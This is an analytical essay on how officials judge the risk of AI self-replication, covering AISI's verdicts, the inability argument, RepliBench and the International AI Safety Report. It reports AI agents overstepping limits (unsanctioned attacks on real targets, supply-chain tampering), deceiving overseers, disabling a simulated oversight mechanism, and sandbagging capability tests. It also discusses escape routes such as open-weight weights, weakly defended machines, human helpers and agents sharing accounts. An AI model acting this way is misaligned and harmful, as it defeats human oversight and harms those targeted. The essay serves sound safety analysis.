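CAISI doesn't appear to have published an overall judgement of the risk from self-replication. AISI has, and its tone changed as models improved:

| Date | AISI's wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Current models "don't present an immediate threat", but this "could change rapidly" | Self-replication |
| December 2025 | Models are "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" | Self-replication |
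| August 2026 | The behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" | The July incident, in which test agents went after real targets |

In April 2025, AISI wrote that models couldn't yet perform every component of replication. By December, it said only that they would probably fail to replicate themselves, a weaker claim that fits the rise in scores. It also warned that future models might replicate themselves outside controlled environments, though it had limited evidence of current models doing so.

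In August 2026, AISI wrote of a "direction of travel that warrants immediate attention" in deception and unsanctioned action by models. It didn't withdraw its verdict from 16 months earlier that replication posed no immediate threat. In October 2026, AISI published a follow-up about "alignment failures" in the incident, which its August title had called "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, so the newer phrase suggests that the model's own tendencies were more to blame. AISI doesn't appear to have revised its December 2025 judgement of self-replication, which covers models released up to October 2025.

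### The inability argument

Both of the 2025 verdicts draw on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a skill that the harm requires. AISI's version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can't replicate across the internet unless it has all the necessary component skills.
2. Current models fail tests of some of those skills.
3. Therefore, current models probably can't replicate.

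A developer could use this in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. AISI published a template for such arguments in November 2024, with hacking as its example. An advantage of an inability argument is that it doesn't depend on filters or monitoring.

The conclusion follows only if the missing skill is necessary and the failed test shows that the AI model lacks it. AISI hedged on both points by limiting its claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of replication, and by concluding only that models "likely" can't replicate.

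The models' failure to set up lasting copies is stronger evidence for the conclusion than their failure to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because an agent can get a computer in other ways but can't replicate without a working copy.

AISI's breakdown may also omit some routes. It starts with an agent extracting its own weights, which an agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need to do. It also treats the agent as working alone. In the July 2026 incident, agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them, so a group of agents might have all the necessary skills between them even if no single agent did. AISI could add a branch whenever somebody finds a new route, and every safety argument depends on some assumptions about the threat, but a developer relying on the old breakdown would have been wrong until then. An inability argument therefore needs regular review.

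The argument doesn't cover copies made with a person's help, because these aren't self-replication by definition. This makes it less reassuring, since a copy on a server rented by a sympathiser could be just as hard to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several reasons why someone might direct an AI system to undermine human control, including malice and a belief that humans should have less control. Some people may also want to remove a system's restrictions because they have become attached to it. Nobody knows how common such people are. A safety case that covered this possibility would have to show that nobody would help or that any help wouldn't be enough, and tests of the model alone can't show either.

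A model may also fail a test it could have passed, either because the testers didn't draw out its full abilities or because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to limits on their deployment.

A model can also fail a test by chance. If it fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit down to 1%. They can also make the argument more robust by giving the model extra help, such as hints or a partly configured machine, and checking that it still fails, since a model that fails with help is very unlikely to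 succeed without it.

In spring 2025 the argument that models couldn't replicate themselves was fairly strong, because they struggled with several separate skills, some of which had no obvious substitute. The argument is much weaker for the best models of late 2026. The Palisade experiment showed that a leading model can usually start a working copy on a suitable, poorly defended machine. The argument now depends mainly on models failing at persistence and at stealing well-defended weights, and AISI has published no recent RepliBench scores for either. The public therefore lacks the test results needed to argue that current models can't replicate, though this doesn't show that they can.

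### Why passing every test wouldn't settle the question

AISI said that passing every component test wouldn't show that a model could carry out the stages in sequence without being caught. In December 2025, it added that passing wouldn't show the model would try to do so spontaneously either.

RepliBench therefore becomes less informative as models improve. A clear failure on a necessary skill is evidence that a model can't replicate itself. But if a model passed everything, AISI would need a more realistic test to tell whether it would probably succeed at replicating on the real internet or almost certainly fail.

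### The argument for preparing early

AISI also argued in April 2025 that it was "crucial" to develop better safeguards and early warning systems before the skills fully emerged, because scores were rising and replication might be especially hard to reverse. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that safeguards take time to build, since otherwise people could wait until the danger was obvious.

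A safeguard can be worth buying even if replication is unlikely. For example, a £1 million safeguard that would halve a £1 billion loss would save £500 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the real loss is very uncertain. The mildest outcome AISI describes is a nuisance comparable to a spam bot, which would justify much less spending.

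AISI said only that replication "may" be especially difficult to reverse. If people could undo a first case, they could learn from it without lasting harm. Running copies of a large model need expensive chips, which their owners can switch off. But anyone can store the weights on an ordinary disk, and nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. Shutting down the running copies therefore looks easier than making sure the model never spreads again.

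Rising scores on simplified tasks may be weak evidence of how models would perform against defended systems. A model might improve from 5% to 60% on RepliBench while its chance of getting past a real company's security stayed close to zero. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. Other experts interviewed for the article said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention.

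This is a good objection to predicting when replication will become possible, but a weaker one to preparing for it, because early warning has to come from tests that models can pass before they can replicate outside a test. If developers waited for models to succeed against strong defences, the first warning might be an actual escape. An agent running on an open-weight model could also avoid strong defences and look for badly protected machines.

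The objection does affect which safeguards make sense. After the July incident, AISI recommended ordinary security measures, such as carefully checking code from outside contributors. These are worth having even if no model ever replicates itself. Restrictions on where companies can use AI agents are harder to justify on the same evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing some of its benefits, and that nobody has a reliable way to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require mandatory measures.

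That report, published in February 2026, compares 12 developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. At the time, only Magic's framework listed autonomous replication by name. Others included related risks such as loss of control or hacking, so they may have covered parts of the problem under another heading.

### Capabilities, motivations and unprompted behaviour

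In April 2025, AISI suggested that the main barriers to models escaping human control "may relate to models' capabilities, rather than their motivations". It based this on the laboratory experiments described earlier. Independence from oversight is useful for many goals, since an agent can't pursue a goal after someone switches it off. If models could recognise this and still hadn't escaped, a natural explanation was that they lacked the skills.

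Eight months later, AISI reported that there wasn't yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. This observation is consistent with the April post's cautious guess about what was holding models back. But it suggests that motivation was a bigger barrier in ordinary use than the post implied, because a model with the motivation but too little skill should make clumsy attempts, which are the easiest kind to notice.

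Models may have judged that they would fail and not tried, or their attempts may have gone unnoticed. AISI described searching past transcripts for sandbagging, but not for attempts at replication. A more likely explanation is that the experiments created unusual conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. If the tendency appears mainly under that kind of pressure, that would explain both the laboratory results and the lack of attempts elsewhere.

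Neither statement fully describes the events of 2026, because agents took actions nobody had requested in order to finish their assigned tasks. AISI concluded that deception in the July incident was a by-product of an agent's attempts to complete its challenge. Scientific American used the more dramatic headline *AI agents went rogue again*. Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that talk of AI going rogue misses what happened, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given.

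The July agent's deception was spontaneous in the sense that nobody asked for it, but the agent wasn't acting independently of its task. The December 2025 definition of self-replication requires only that nobody explicitly prompts the copying. Suppose an agent has a week of work left, but its server will shut down tomorrow. If it copied itself to another machine to finish the job, it would meet that definition even without any general inclination to escape. It would only need to persist with its task and disregard limits on how to complete it, as the July agent did.

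This makes AISI's April 2025 suggestion more plausible than it looked in December, though how often agents behave this way is still uncertain. AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because AISI is a government body and was publishing an account of its own mistakes.

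Anthropic's four other incidents are weaker evidence about motivation, because the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which suggests that such cases are rare, although it may have missed some. But newer models evidently aren't always less likely to overstep. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

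### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats replication as part of a wider risk, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. It concludes that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They show early signs of the relevant skills, but to cause loss of control they would need to combine many of them over long periods in the real world. Replication is only one of these skills, and a self-replicating spam bot could be a nuisance without causing loss of control in this sense.

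According to the report, loss of control would require a system with enough capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. AISI's inability argument deals only with capability. The environment matters because an agent's owner may have supplied what the agent couldn't get itself. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud account can rent machines without passing an identity check, while a customer-service chatbot can't rent any.

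The *International AI Safety Report* reaches a conclusion close to AISI's, but it isn't independent confirmation. It relies on AISI's 2025 tests for its claim that models can't reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing identity checks, and it charts results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the British government commissioned the work and AISI houses its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement by AI scientists, also concludes that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

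Parts of the assessment were soon out of date. In February 2026 the report said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. By May, AISI had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete most of its attempts at a 32-step network attack. The report's broader conclusion has held up better, since no published test has shown an agent obtaining its own resources, copying itself and surviving for long against defenders.

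The experts also disagree about the future. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control of AI, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A replication test can provide evidence about AI's abilities, but not about how well monitoring will work or where companies will deploy their agents.

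### Critics who worry more about people

Watkins told Live Science that the more realistic near-term danger is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. He considers self-replication less urgent than existing threats such as ransomware and stolen login details. A September 2025 study cited in the article argued that an agent's ability to copy itself doesn't make it dangerous, and that its objectives, persistence and access to tools matter much more.

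These critics are probably right for now. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report noted, while nobody has documented an AI system replicating itself in the wild without human help. A criminal also has a motive and can do whatever the agent can't. This is a reason to give misuse more attention, but it doesn't show that replication skills are harmless. A criminal who told an agent to spread would supply the motive that models may lack, and might then be unable to stop it. The July incident also involved no malicious human. AISI concluded from it and from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that agents in internal research can cause harm, as can deliberate misuse of public models.

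### Critics who think official assessments too reassuring

Other critics doubt that tests before release can offer much reassurance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only afterwards. Long runs on networked systems are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute wants developers to rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly deciding whether to keep them running.

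This criticism applies to RepliBench too, since its separate tasks can't show how an agent would behave after weeks of real work. But monitoring during use can't fully replace testing, because if replication is hard to reverse, developers need some evidence before they give a model the access it would need to escape.

A finding of weak evidence can sound more reassuring than it should. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* stresses that its verdict of "weak plausibility" reflects the immaturity of the tests, not a low risk. AISI gave similar warnings about its own results and didn't declare models safe, but its short verdicts are easier to misread because they are repeated without the caveats.

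"Unlikely to succeed" is particularly hard to interpret because AISI attached no probability to it. If 100 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63% if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, but only about 1% if each had a 0.01% chance. Both rates fit AISI's wording, but they would justify very different levels of concern about widely used models.
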